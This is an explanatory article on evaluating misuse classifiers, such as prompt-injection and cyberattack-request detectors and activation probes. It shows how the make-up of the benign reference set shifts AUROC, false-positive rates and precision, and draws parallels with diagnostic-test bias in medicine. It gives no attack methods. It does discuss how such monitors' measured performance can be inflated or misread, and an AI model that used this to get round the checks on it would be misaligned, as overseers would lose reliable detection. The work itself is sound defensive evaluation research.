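# Choosing the Benign Reference Set When Evaluating Misuse Classifiers

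## What AUROC measures and what a benign reference set is

A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely each input to an AI system is to belong to a defined category of misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers commonly judge such a classifier by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well the scores separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. The harmless inputs form the benign reference set. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses this set, and the choice can change the AUROC substantially.

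A detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts it is tested on. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. On its own test split, the resulting detector, DeBERTa-v3-FT, had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5. At the same threshold, it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim picked from public collections because the prompts dealt with security, system prompts or related subjects. They warn that the 31.4% figure is not a forecast for deployment, because nobody knows what share of a given product's traffic resembles those 872 prompts.

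### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Misuse classifiers come in several designs. A text classifier uses only the words of the input. It can be as simple as a logistic regression on word frequencies, or it can be a fine-tuned language model like DeBERTa-v3-FT. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the input along with a written description of the misuse and answers whether the input fits the description. A probe is a small model, often just a linear function, that reads the internal activations of the AI system being monitored. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes for cyberattack requests developed at Google DeepMind, notes that the system computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Developers also combine designs. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*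 (2026) has a linear probe as its first stage and a larger ensemble of classifiers as its second.

A text classifier or probe gives each input a score, and someone has to choose a threshold for turning scores into decisions. The system flags every input that scores above the threshold and lets the rest through. It may then block a flagged input, run a second check or send it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also raises more false alarms.

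Prompted language models fit this scheme less well. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, the prompted model returns only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to vary. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) gets a graded score from a prompted model by using the probability that the model assigned to the word "true" when it gave its verdict.

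Two rates describe a classifier at a fixed threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful inputs (positives) that score above the threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs (negatives) that score above it.

### AUROC by counting pairs

Suppose a classifier gives three harmful inputs the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless inputs the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three harmful inputs and one of the four harmless ones, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 25%. At a threshold of 0.35, the TPR rises to 100% and the FPR stays at 25%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this pair of rates for every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical.

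AUROC is the area under that curve. It also equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counted as half. For $m$ positives with scores $p_i$ and $n$ negatives with scores $q_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = q_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A value of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, and 0.5 is what random scores would give.

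The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four negatives, and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than every negative except the one at 0.6. The positive therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 11/12, or about 0.917. The area under the ROC curve is the same. The curve's height is 2/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1 = 11/12.

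Now take out the harmless input that scored 0.1 and put in another harmless input, one that scores 0.8.

| Harmful input's score | Wins against 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Wins against 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| AUROC | 0.917 | 0.75 |

One harmless input out of four lowered the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.75, even though the classifier, the harmful inputs and their scores stayed the same.

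Adding a thousand copies of each harmless input would not change the AUROC, because every pair would still contain one positive and one negative. AUROC therefore does not depend on how rare misuse is, but it does depend on what the harmless inputs are like. When a benign set mixes several kinds of input, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their shares of the set.

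AUROC also covers every threshold, including those that no operator would use. A system that flags 40% of harmless requests is useless, but that stretch of the curve counts towards the area as much as any other. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared a range of detectors on 384 attacks and 384 harmless prompts from sources that the detectors had not met in training. One detector, a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.83. A hybrid that added word-based and rule-based signals to it had 0.80. With the threshold set so that 1% of the harmless prompts raised an alarm, the plain version caught 19% of the attacks and the hybrid 2%. (One per cent of 384 is about four prompts, so these two figures are rough.)

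### Four kinds of harmless input

Cybersecurity provides good examples because, as Kramár and colleagues observe, attack requests look much like the everyday work of people who defend systems and somewhat like ordinary programming. In the examples here, the target category, or the kind of misuse the classifier is meant to detect, is requests for help breaking into other people's computers.

*Ordinary traffic* is harmless input as users send it. Most of it has nothing to do with the target category. For example, a user might ask for a function that sorts a list of dates, or for a politer version of an email.

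*Topic-adjacent inputs* are harmless inputs on the same subject as the target category, such as a student's question about what a firewall does. The question is clearly not an attack, but a classifier that has only learned to detect talk of computer security might flag it.

*Hard negatives* are benign examples that are easy to mistake for the target category because they share its vocabulary, form or apparent purpose. The Google DeepMind team had security experts collect and label such requests, including one for an explanation of how attackers exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software to breach the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Someone planning a similar break-in could send the same request, but the breach is in the past and the explanation is standard teaching material.

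*Matched negatives* are hard negatives that are each paired with one positive and differ from it, as far as possible, only in what makes the positive harmful. For example, a positive might be a request for an email in the name of a company's IT department that gets staff to type their passwords into a page the sender controls. Its matched negative could be a request for an email from the same department that tells staff to report any message asking for their passwords. The two requests have the same length and setting and share most of their words.

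Deciding what a match should hold constant takes some thought. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied AI agents that read emails and files, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. They paired each moment just after an agent had read such an instruction with the same moment in an attack-free run of the same task. This "clean twin" rules out the possibility that a probe merely reacts to the stage of the conversation, but not that it reacts to the conspicuous block of formatting in which the attack arrives. So they added a look-alike, which keeps the formatting but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice.

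The categories overlap. Ordinary traffic is defined by where the inputs come from, and the other kinds by what they are like. A large enough sample of ordinary traffic will therefore contain some topic-adjacent inputs and some hard negatives, at whatever rate users send them. The 872 prompts that tripped DeBERTa-v3-FT were topic-adjacent because Shire and Kim selected them by subject, not because any detector had flagged them, and many also turned out to be hard negatives.

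### Base rate and precision

The base rate is the share of all traffic that belongs to the target category, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that really belong to it. Precision decides what a reviewer's working day looks like. It depends on the base rate, which AUROC ignores. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

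Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, and a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are misuse, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are misuse, is therefore 90 out of about 1,090, or about 8%. On a test set that is half misuse and half harmless requests, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 99.9%.

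Researchers in network intrusion detection call this the base-rate fallacy, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits the analysis to Axelsson. At realistic volumes, even an FPR of 1% means thousands of false alarms a day. Test sets seldom reflect realistic base rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, and in the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. They also calculated how precise their own detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879, would be if 2% of sessions were attacks. Its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, compared with 2% for flagging sessions at random.

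The benign reference set affects precision through the FPR. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions, that detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator who knew the exact base rate but not the mix of harmless sessions could therefore misjudge precision by a factor of three. Their sessions are synthetic, so the range may differ in real traffic.

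### Three questions an evaluation may ask

People run evaluations for different reasons, and the right benign inputs depend on the reason.

One reason is to estimate how the classifier will behave in deployment, including how many users it will inconvenience and how many alerts reviewers will face. This requires ordinary traffic in its natural proportions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work as the two-stage system above, reports refusal rates on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the chatbot service Claude.ai. Such a sample provides little information about rare kinds of input. If one conversation in a thousand were a hard negative, the sample would contain about five of them.

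A benign reference set can also be used to test whether the classifier detects misuse or only its topic. Hard negatives and matched negatives are suitable for this because they keep the topic but remove the harm. Ordinary traffic is not, because a classifier that flagged every mention of hacking would do very well against requests about dates and emails. However, error rates on hard and matched negatives are not estimates for normal traffic, where such inputs may be rare.

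A developer may instead want to choose the better of two classifiers. Both then have to be tested on the same inputs, which must be difficult enough to tell them apart. Kale and Vishwanath found that all of their classifiers scored near 1.00 on the usual test for injection probes, including some that flagged most of the clean twins. Even on a harder test, which classifier does best can depend on the benign set. Akinrele and Gowda found that the best detector changed from one test set to the next. A detector using simple word frequencies outperformed fine-tuned language models on the set whose harmless prompts imitate the wording of attacks. The attacks also differed between those sets, so the change can't be attributed to the benign prompts alone.

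In Kramár and colleagues' results, the selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.58% of short attack requests, so their false alarm rates can be compared directly. The prompted model raised fewer false alarms on ordinary programming requests (0.3% against 0.7%) but about twice as many on hard negatives (14.09% against 6.71%). The table gives no error bars, and the gap on ordinary requests could be chance, but taken at face value, which classifier does better depends on the benign set used.

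Someone then has to decide which false alarms matter more. The Google DeepMind team compares classifiers by a weighted error in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much as the rate on hard negatives, because they want almost never to flag an ordinary user but can accept an occasional false alarm on a security question. Over all their test sets, the prompted model has a slightly lower weighted error than the probe, 2.04% against 2.64%. A company whose customers are mostly security analysts would have reason to choose different weights and might well prefer the probe.

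## The mathematics of the benign mix

The Google DeepMind team chooses its weights openly. AUROC also has weights, and whoever assembles the benign reference set fixes them, often without meaning to, by deciding how many inputs of each kind to include.

### AUROC as a weighted average

Suppose that a benign reference set consists of several strata. A stratum is a defined group of inputs, such as everyday programming requests or questions about computer security. Stratum $k$ has the share $w_k$, and the shares add up to 1. Let $S^+$ be the score of a randomly drawn positive, $S^-$ the score of a randomly drawn negative, and $S^-_k$ the score of a negative drawn from stratum $k$. Drawing a negative from the whole set is the same as picking a stratum with probability $w_k$ and then drawing from within it. So

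$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) = \sum_k w_k\, P(S^+ > S^-_k) = \sum_k w_k A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the AUROC of the same positives against stratum $k$ alone. Ties count as half on both sides and make no difference to the result.

The overall AUROC therefore lies between the lowest and the highest $A_k$. Moving one percentage point of the benign set from one stratum to another changes the overall AUROC by a hundredth of the gap between their AUROCs.

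Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove the identity in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, a study of how risk scores treat different groups of people. In one example, they trained a logistic regression on criminal records to rank people who did not reoffend above people who went on to commit a violent crime. It ranked a random non-reoffender above a random Black reoffender 76.6% of the time, and above a random white reoffender 64.1% of the time. The model's AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.641 to 0.766, depending on the racial mix of the reoffenders in the test set. Their full identity also splits the positives into groups, so changing the kinds of misuse also changes the AUROC, and a fair comparison of two benign sets has to use the same positives.

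The base rate does not affect AUROC because the identity contains only the shares within the negatives. AUROC can still change from one population to another, because those shares can change. The two effects are easy to confuse because an evaluator who wants more negatives usually gets them from a new source, which changes both the base rate and the shares. For example, adding 10,000 everyday prompts to a benign set of 500 security questions affects AUROC because it cuts the share of security questions from 100% to under 5%, not because it changes the ratio of positives to negatives.

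Jiménez-Valverde, Acevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Discrimination capacity in species distribution models*, ran a simulation that separates the two effects. They generated 10,000 cases with a well-calibrated score, meaning that about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 were positives, and likewise for every other score. With the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the AUROC was 0.83. It rose to 0.96 when they removed most of the cases with middling scores, and fell to 0.59 when they removed most of the cases with extreme scores. They thinned both ends equally, so positives stayed at about half of the sample, and the calibration did not change either. An evaluator who discards every request on which the labellers disagreed is probably also removing middling cases, which inflates the AUROC.

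### When two classifiers change places

Suppose that classifier A has an AUROC of 0.995 against ordinary traffic and 0.80 against hard negatives, and that classifier B has 0.97 and 0.90. If hard negatives make up a share $w$ of the benign set and ordinary traffic makes up the rest, then

$$\text{AUROC}_A = 0.995 - 0.195\,w, \qquad \text{AUROC}_B = 0.97 - 0.07\,w.$$

A has the higher AUROC with 1% hard negatives (0.993 to 0.969), but B has the higher AUROC with 50% (0.935 to 0.898). They tie at 0.956 when $0.025 = 0.125\,w$, which gives 20% hard negatives.

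Two teams could therefore test the same pair of classifiers on the same misuse, make no mistakes, and recommend different ones. A team that samples its benign set from real traffic might well end up near 1%, while a team that builds a benchmark from equal parts of easy and tricky prompts is at 50%. (Reversals like this also turn up in published test sets.)

A reversal is possible only if each classifier has the higher AUROC against at least one stratum. If A had the higher AUROC against both ordinary traffic and hard negatives, it would have the higher overall AUROC under every mix. So it makes sense to compare the classifiers on each stratum first, and to debate the shares only if the results are split.

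### Where the false alarms come from

At a fixed threshold $t$, the false-positive rate follows the same rule:

$$\text{FPR}(t) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{FPR}_k(t).$$

Suppose hard negatives are 1% of harmless traffic, and the classifier flags 30% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million harmless requests, 10,000 are hard negatives, and 3,000 of these raise false alarms. The other 990,000 requests raise 990. Hard negatives therefore account for about 75% of the false alarms.

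The overall FPR in this example is 0.4%. An evaluation that omitted hard negatives would give an FPR of 0.1%, and reviewers who planned around that figure would get four times as many false alarms as they expected. If hard negatives were 2% of traffic instead of 1%, the overall FPR would be 0.7%. The same change would lower classifier A's AUROC by only 0.002, so a team that watched AUROC alone would hardly notice.

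### The left edge of the ROC curve

Suppose again that 1 request in 10,000 is misuse and that a classifier catches 90% of it. If the operator wants at least half of the flagged requests to be real misuse, the precision formula gives a maximum FPR of about 0.009%. The usable thresholds then all lie in the first ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. The area under the curve in that range is at most 0.00009, however good the classifier is, and the rest of the AUROC comes from thresholds that the operator will never use.

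A classifier can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at low FPRs. For example, suppose one harmless request in a thousand scores higher than every misuse request, and the rest score lower. Each misuse request then scores higher than 99.9% of harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.999. But at any FPR below 0.1%, the classifier catches no misuse, because the highest scores all belong to harmless requests.

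As an operator lowers the threshold from its highest value, hard negatives tend to raise the first false alarms, because they resemble the positives and so score high. They can account for most of the false positives at the left edge of the ROC curve even when they are a tiny part of the benign set.

As misuse becomes rarer, the part of the ROC curve that matters to an operator shrinks further towards the left edge. This explains why AUROC can mislead when the data are highly imbalanced, as the survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) warns.

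### Partial AUROC

One remedy is to measure only that part of the curve. The partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate $f$ is the area under the curve between 0 and $f$, usually divided by $f$ so that a perfect classifier gets 1:

$$\text{pAUROC}(f) = \frac{1}{f}\int_0^f \text{ROC}(u)\,du,$$

where $\text{ROC}(u)$ is the TPR at an FPR of $u$. Biostatisticians developed the measure with uses such as medical screening in mind, where, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains, a test needs a very low FPR.

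Partial AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input outscores a random harmless input from the top-scoring share $f$ of the benign set. In the earlier example with harmful inputs at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, only the highest-scoring of the four harmless inputs, at 0.6, counts up to an FPR of 25%. Two of the three harmful inputs outscore it, so the partial AUROC is 0.67. If a harmless input that scores 0.8 replaces the one at 0.1, only the new input counts, and only one harmful input outscores it. The partial AUROC falls by half, to 0.33, whereas the full AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.75.

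Partial AUROC in effect counts only the negatives that are hardest for the classifier under test. The weighted-average identity does not hold for it, because whether a given negative counts depends on the scores of all the others. An evaluator who knows the partial AUROC against each stratum can't work out the partial AUROC for a mixture of them, and has to compute it from the scores. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) makes the related point that, unlike full AUROC, partial AUROC is not a simple sum over pairs.

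Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, object that a limit on the FPR controls the TPR only indirectly, so some of the partial AUC may come from thresholds at which the classifier catches very little. Their two-way version also sets a minimum TPR, so it compares the highest-scoring negatives with the lower-scoring positives. This would suit an operator who has no use for a detector that misses most misuse.

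### Should TPR at a low FPR replace AUROC?

A simpler remedy is to choose an FPR that the operator can tolerate and report the TPR there. Researchers who study membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data, have largely adopted this approach. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues that earlier work focused on FPRs too high to mean much in practice. Some papers reported precision and recall that corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%. The paper recommends reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR region easier to see. At an FPR of 0.1%, one known attack had a TPR of 0%, lower than the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

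*LeakBoost* (2026), a more recent paper in that field, uses TPR at low FPR and partial AUROC as its main metrics and gives full AUROC only for comparison with older work. It argues that partial AUROC is more stable than TPR at low FPR because it summarises a range of thresholds. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, regard partial AUROC as a compromise with no clinically relevant interpretation. They prefer the TPR at a chosen FPR because it is the percentage of cases that a test detects. Their argument seems stronger for a misuse classifier with one threshold, since an operator can act on "it catches 60% of misuse at the false-alarm rate we can tolerate".

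The case for the switch applies to misuse classifiers too, since AUROC leaves little room to compare classifiers that all score close to 1. On the test split of their own training data, Akinrele and Gowda found AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.986 for two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. At a 1% FPR, RoBERTa caught 55% of the attacks and DeBERTa 74%. (The split had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allows no false alarms at all, and a single odd prompt could account for much of the difference.)

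TPR at a low FPR also depends on the benign mix, often more strongly than AUROC does. When the FPR is fixed at 0.1%, the top-scoring 0.1% of the benign set determines the threshold. Hard negatives can make up most of that 0.1% even if they are only 1% of the whole set.

Classifiers A and B can show how large the effect is. Assume that, for each classifier, the scores of positives, ordinary traffic and hard negatives follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The AUROCs given above then fix the distances between the curves, and with them the TPR for any mix:

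| Hard negatives in the benign set | AUROC, A | AUROC, B | TPR at 0.1% FPR, A | TPR at 0.1% FPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.995 | 0.970 | 71% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.969 | 45% | 32% |
| 2% | 0.991 | 0.969 | 32% | 31% |
| 20% | 0.956 | 0.956 | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.898 | 0.935 | 5% | 14% |

Raising the share of hard negatives from zero to 1% lowers classifier A's AUROC by 0.002, but its TPR drops from 71% to 45%. The two classifiers tie at 20% hard negatives under AUROC and at a little over 2% under TPR. The exact figures don't matter much, because real scores rarely follow normal distributions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that assumption.

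Akinrele and Gowda's results for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf injection detector, are consistent with this. On the test set whose harmless prompts imitate the wording of attacks, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. On a larger, conventional set, which has different attacks as well as different harmless prompts, it had the highest TPR of the detectors they compared at both rates.

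*ImpMIA* (2025) uses the following result against AUROC, but it also supports the reply. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, two membership inference attacks had AUROCs of about 0.81, yet one of them, GradNorm, failed at low FPRs. The paper's explanation is that GradNorm relies on the model's confidence, and that the model happened to have low confidence on the non-members, which are the negatives in this test. A more suitable set of non-members would presumably have exposed GradNorm's weakness even under AUROC.

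Reporting TPR at a low FPR instead of AUROC excludes useless thresholds, but it makes a realistic benign mix more important. A TPR at 0.1% FPR is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the benign set was hard. One way around this is to fix the threshold instead of the FPR and report the TPR along with each benign stratum's FPR, since none of these numbers depends on the mix. Readers can then calculate an overall FPR using the shares in their own traffic, although they would still need a new threshold to bring it back to a target.

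### Misuse hidden in the benign set

Benign sets drawn from real traffic will usually contain some misuse that nobody has spotted. Let $c$ be the share of this contamination, and $A$ the AUROC against the genuinely harmless inputs. Assume for now that the hidden misuse is distributed like the known positives, so that its scores follow the same distribution. The hidden misuse is then one more stratum. A known positive outscores a hidden one half the time, so the AUROC against that stratum is 1/2, and the weighted-average identity gives

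$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}.$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general formula that also allows for harmless inputs among the positives. If these make up a share $a$ of the positives, the measured AUROC is $(1-a-c)A + (a+c)/2$.

Contamination of 0.1% hardly matters for AUROC. It lowers a true value of 0.99 to 0.9895, and the loss can never exceed 0.0005. Contamination also doesn't change which of two classifiers has the higher AUROC, because the formula scales every classifier's AUROC in the same way. Menon and colleagues show that developers can therefore train a model to maximise AUROC on contaminated data without knowing $c$.

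A threshold set at 0.1% FPR is another matter. Suppose that the benign set has 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are hidden misuse, and that the operator picks the threshold that flags exactly 100 of the 100,000. A good classifier gives misuse high scores, so much of this allowance goes on real misuse that the evaluation counts as false alarms. In symbols,

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR} + c\,\text{TPR}.$$

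When $c$ and the measured FPR are both 0.1%, the true FPR is about 0.1% × (1 − TPR). If the classifier still catches 90% of misuse at that threshold, the true FPR is 0.01%, a tenth of what the operator wanted. How much more misuse the classifier misses as a result depends on the shape of the curve. Under the bell-curve assumption and with no hard negatives, classifier A would catch 61% of misuse instead of 71%.

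With more contamination, no classifier can score well. The measured FPR is at least $c$ times the TPR, so at a measured FPR of $f$ the TPR can't exceed $f/c$. If 0.5% of the benign set is misuse and the operator allows a measured FPR of 0.1%, even a perfect classifier will appear to catch at most 20% of misuse. Contamination therefore has to be small relative to the target FPR. If an evaluator uses raw, unlabelled traffic as the benign set, $c$ equals the base rate of misuse. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a threshold set at 0.1% FPR would shift only slightly, but one set at 0.01% would be badly off.

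Solving the equation for the true FPR gives the correction (measured FPR − $c$ × TPR) / (1 − $c$), a special case of one that Menon and colleagues use. The correction requires $c$, but they point out that contaminated data do not determine $c$ without further assumptions. At low FPRs, a small error in $c$ can change the result a lot. If the measured FPR is 0.1% and the TPR is 61%, the corrected FPR is 0.07% for a $c$ of 0.05% and below 0.01% for a $c$ of 0.15%.

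All of this assumes that the hidden misuse looks like the known misuse. It may well be subtler, because the obvious cases are the ones that reviewers and earlier filters find. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) deals with the general problem, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the input. For AUROC, the 1/2 in the formula becomes $H$, the AUROC of the known positives against the hidden ones:

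$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-c)\,A + c\,H.$$

If the classifier gives subtle misuse low scores, $H$ is well above 1/2 and the measured AUROC falls less. The threshold also stays closer to where it should be, since the hidden misuse takes up less of the false-alarm allowance. But the evaluation counts missed misuse as correct behaviour, so it can favour the worse classifier. Suppose two classifiers both have an $A$ of 0.95, and 1% of the benign set is subtle misuse that the labellers missed. The first classifier recognises subtle misuse as readily as the obvious kind, so its $H$ is 0.5 and its measured AUROC is 0.9455. The second can't tell subtle misuse from harmless requests, so its $H$ is 0.95 and its measured AUROC is 0.95, slightly higher than the first's.

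### Comparing within a topic

Much of a misuse classifier's AUROC can come from recognising the topic, and medical tests have a similar problem with age. Doctors screen for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. Men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA anyway, so part of the test's apparent accuracy is due to age. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposes an ROC curve that removes this part. A covariate is any variable that may affect the score, such as age in the PSA test, and the obvious one for misuse classifiers is topic.

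To construct the curve at an FPR of 1%, the evaluator finds a separate threshold for each topic, such that 1% of the harmless inputs on that topic score above it. The evaluator then counts the share of positives that score above the threshold for their own topic, and repeats this for every other FPR. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative on the same topic. If $v_k$ is the share of the positives that belong to topic $k$, and $A_{kk}$ is the AUROC of the positives on that topic against the negatives on the same topic, then

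$$\text{covariate-adjusted AUROC} = \sum_k v_k A_{kk}.$$

For example, a classifier might have an AUROC of 0.80 for hacking misuse against harmless security requests and 0.90 for biology misuse against harmless biology requests. If 70% of the misuse concerns hacking and 30% concerns biology, the adjusted AUROC is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.83. The weights are each topic's share of the misuse, so the topic shares of the benign set do not affect the result. Adding 100,000 recipe requests to the benign set would not change it. The result still depends on the kinds of harmless request within each topic.

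Ordinary AUROC, which pools all topics, can be higher or lower than the adjusted figure. Janes and colleagues illustrate both cases with simulated data from two medical centres, where a test is equally accurate but gives higher readings at one. When 83% of people at the high-reading centre have the disease, against 36% at the other, the pooled curve overstates the test's accuracy, because a high reading is partly a sign that the person attended the centre where the disease is more common. When half the people at each centre have the disease, the pooled curve understates the test's accuracy, because healthy people at the high-reading centre score higher than some patients at the other. Pooled AUROC would likewise be too low for a classifier that gave every German prompt a slightly higher score than its English equivalent, if misuse were equally common in both languages.

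The pooled and adjusted AUROCs can differ widely. In another simulated example from Janes and Pepe, a score and a covariate each separate cases from controls fairly well, but the correlation between them is 0.9. The example's parameters imply a pooled AUROC of about 0.86 and an adjusted one of about 0.60. A misuse classifier that mostly detects the topic would produce similar figures.

The analysis still needs the adjustment when the negatives are chosen to match the positives. Janes and Pepe warn that pooling the data from a matched study gives a curve that is too low, because pooling still compares positives with negatives from other groups. They demonstrate the correct analysis on blood samples from 429 men who later developed prostate cancer and 1,287 men of matching age who did not. With the FPR held at 5% at every age, PSA detected 27% of the cases (95% confidence interval 23% to 32%).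 An evaluator who pairs each misuse request with a harmless one on the same topic likewise has to compare scores within topics.

The adjusted curve measures how well a classifier recognises harm once the topic is known. It does not predict the false alarms in a deployment that uses one threshold for all topics, because the calculation sets a separate threshold for each topic. It may also understate a classifier's value where the topic is itself good evidence of misuse. For such covariates, Janes and Pepe suggest combining the covariate with the score and measuring how much the score adds. The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the topics. A harmless request about computer security in general may be easy to distinguish from a request for a phishing email, but a harmless request about phishing emails is much closer to a matched negative.

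## What medicine, ecology and drug discovery found about comparison groups

Covariate adjustment helps only if the evaluator starts with sensible negatives. Medical researchers, ecologists and chemists have all had to choose negatives for their own classifiers, and poor choices have produced misleading figures in all three fields.

### Very sick patients and healthy volunteers

A convenient way to evaluate a medical test is to try it on patients with a confirmed diagnosis and on healthy volunteers. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that the patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, so the TPR comes out too high. Healthy volunteers seldom have other conditions that could trigger the test, so the FPR comes out too low. Doctors mostly use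 the test on people between these extremes, whose symptoms could have several causes.

According to Elie and Coste (2008) in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention in 1978 to the fact that a test's error rates can differ between groups of patients, depending on the severity of the disease, its location in the body and the patients' other features. Researchers now call this variation a spectrum effect. For misuse classifiers, healthy volunteers are like requests to sort a list of dates, and patients with a similar but different disease are like hard negatives.

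*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) used a regression on 218 evaluations of medical tests, from 184 studies, to compare evaluations of the same test that differed in design. Evaluations that used a separate control group gave better results than those in an ordinary clinical population, by a factor of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

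Later writers, including Pavlou and colleagues, summarise this as a threefold overestimate of performance. The factor of three applies to the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{TPR}/(1-\text{TPR})}{\text{FPR}/(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

A test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) of (0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) = 16. Suppose the choice of control group makes the test look better than it is and triples the DOR to 48. If the TPR stayed at 80%, the FPR would appear to be about 8% instead of 20%. For a test with the same DOR at every threshold, the AUROC would rise from 0.87 to 0.94. This is a serious error, but much smaller than a threefold increase in DOR suggests.

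The estimate also can't be attributed to the controls alone, because studies with a separate control group often have unusually sick patients as well, and the studies being compared may differ in other ways. Lijmer and colleagues found that other flaws inflated the results. For example, the DOR was 2.2 times as high in studies that confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight quality criteria.

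The convenient design, which uses a separate control group, remained common. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, covers 57 studies that used it and 18 that tested a single group of patients. The reviewers judged all 57 to be at high risk of bias because the design leaves out patients who are difficult to diagnose.

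Leaving out inconclusive results similarly inflates measured performance. Some heart scans are unreadable, for instance because calcium obscures the arteries. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the AUROC was 0.93 if every unreadable scan counted as an error, and 0.96 to 0.99 under other approaches, such as excluding those patients. An evaluator who uses a language model as a classifier risks the same inflation by dropping the prompts on which it gave no usable verdict.

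### Controls who are too similar

In a two-gate design, researchers recruit people with the disease and people without it by separate criteria. In a single-gate design, they recruit everyone by the same criterion, such as a particular symptom, and then find out who has the disease. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* lists four designs from *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2005). Two of them are two-gate designs, one with healthy controls and the other with controls who have a different disease that doctors might confuse with the target disease (an "alternative diagnosis").

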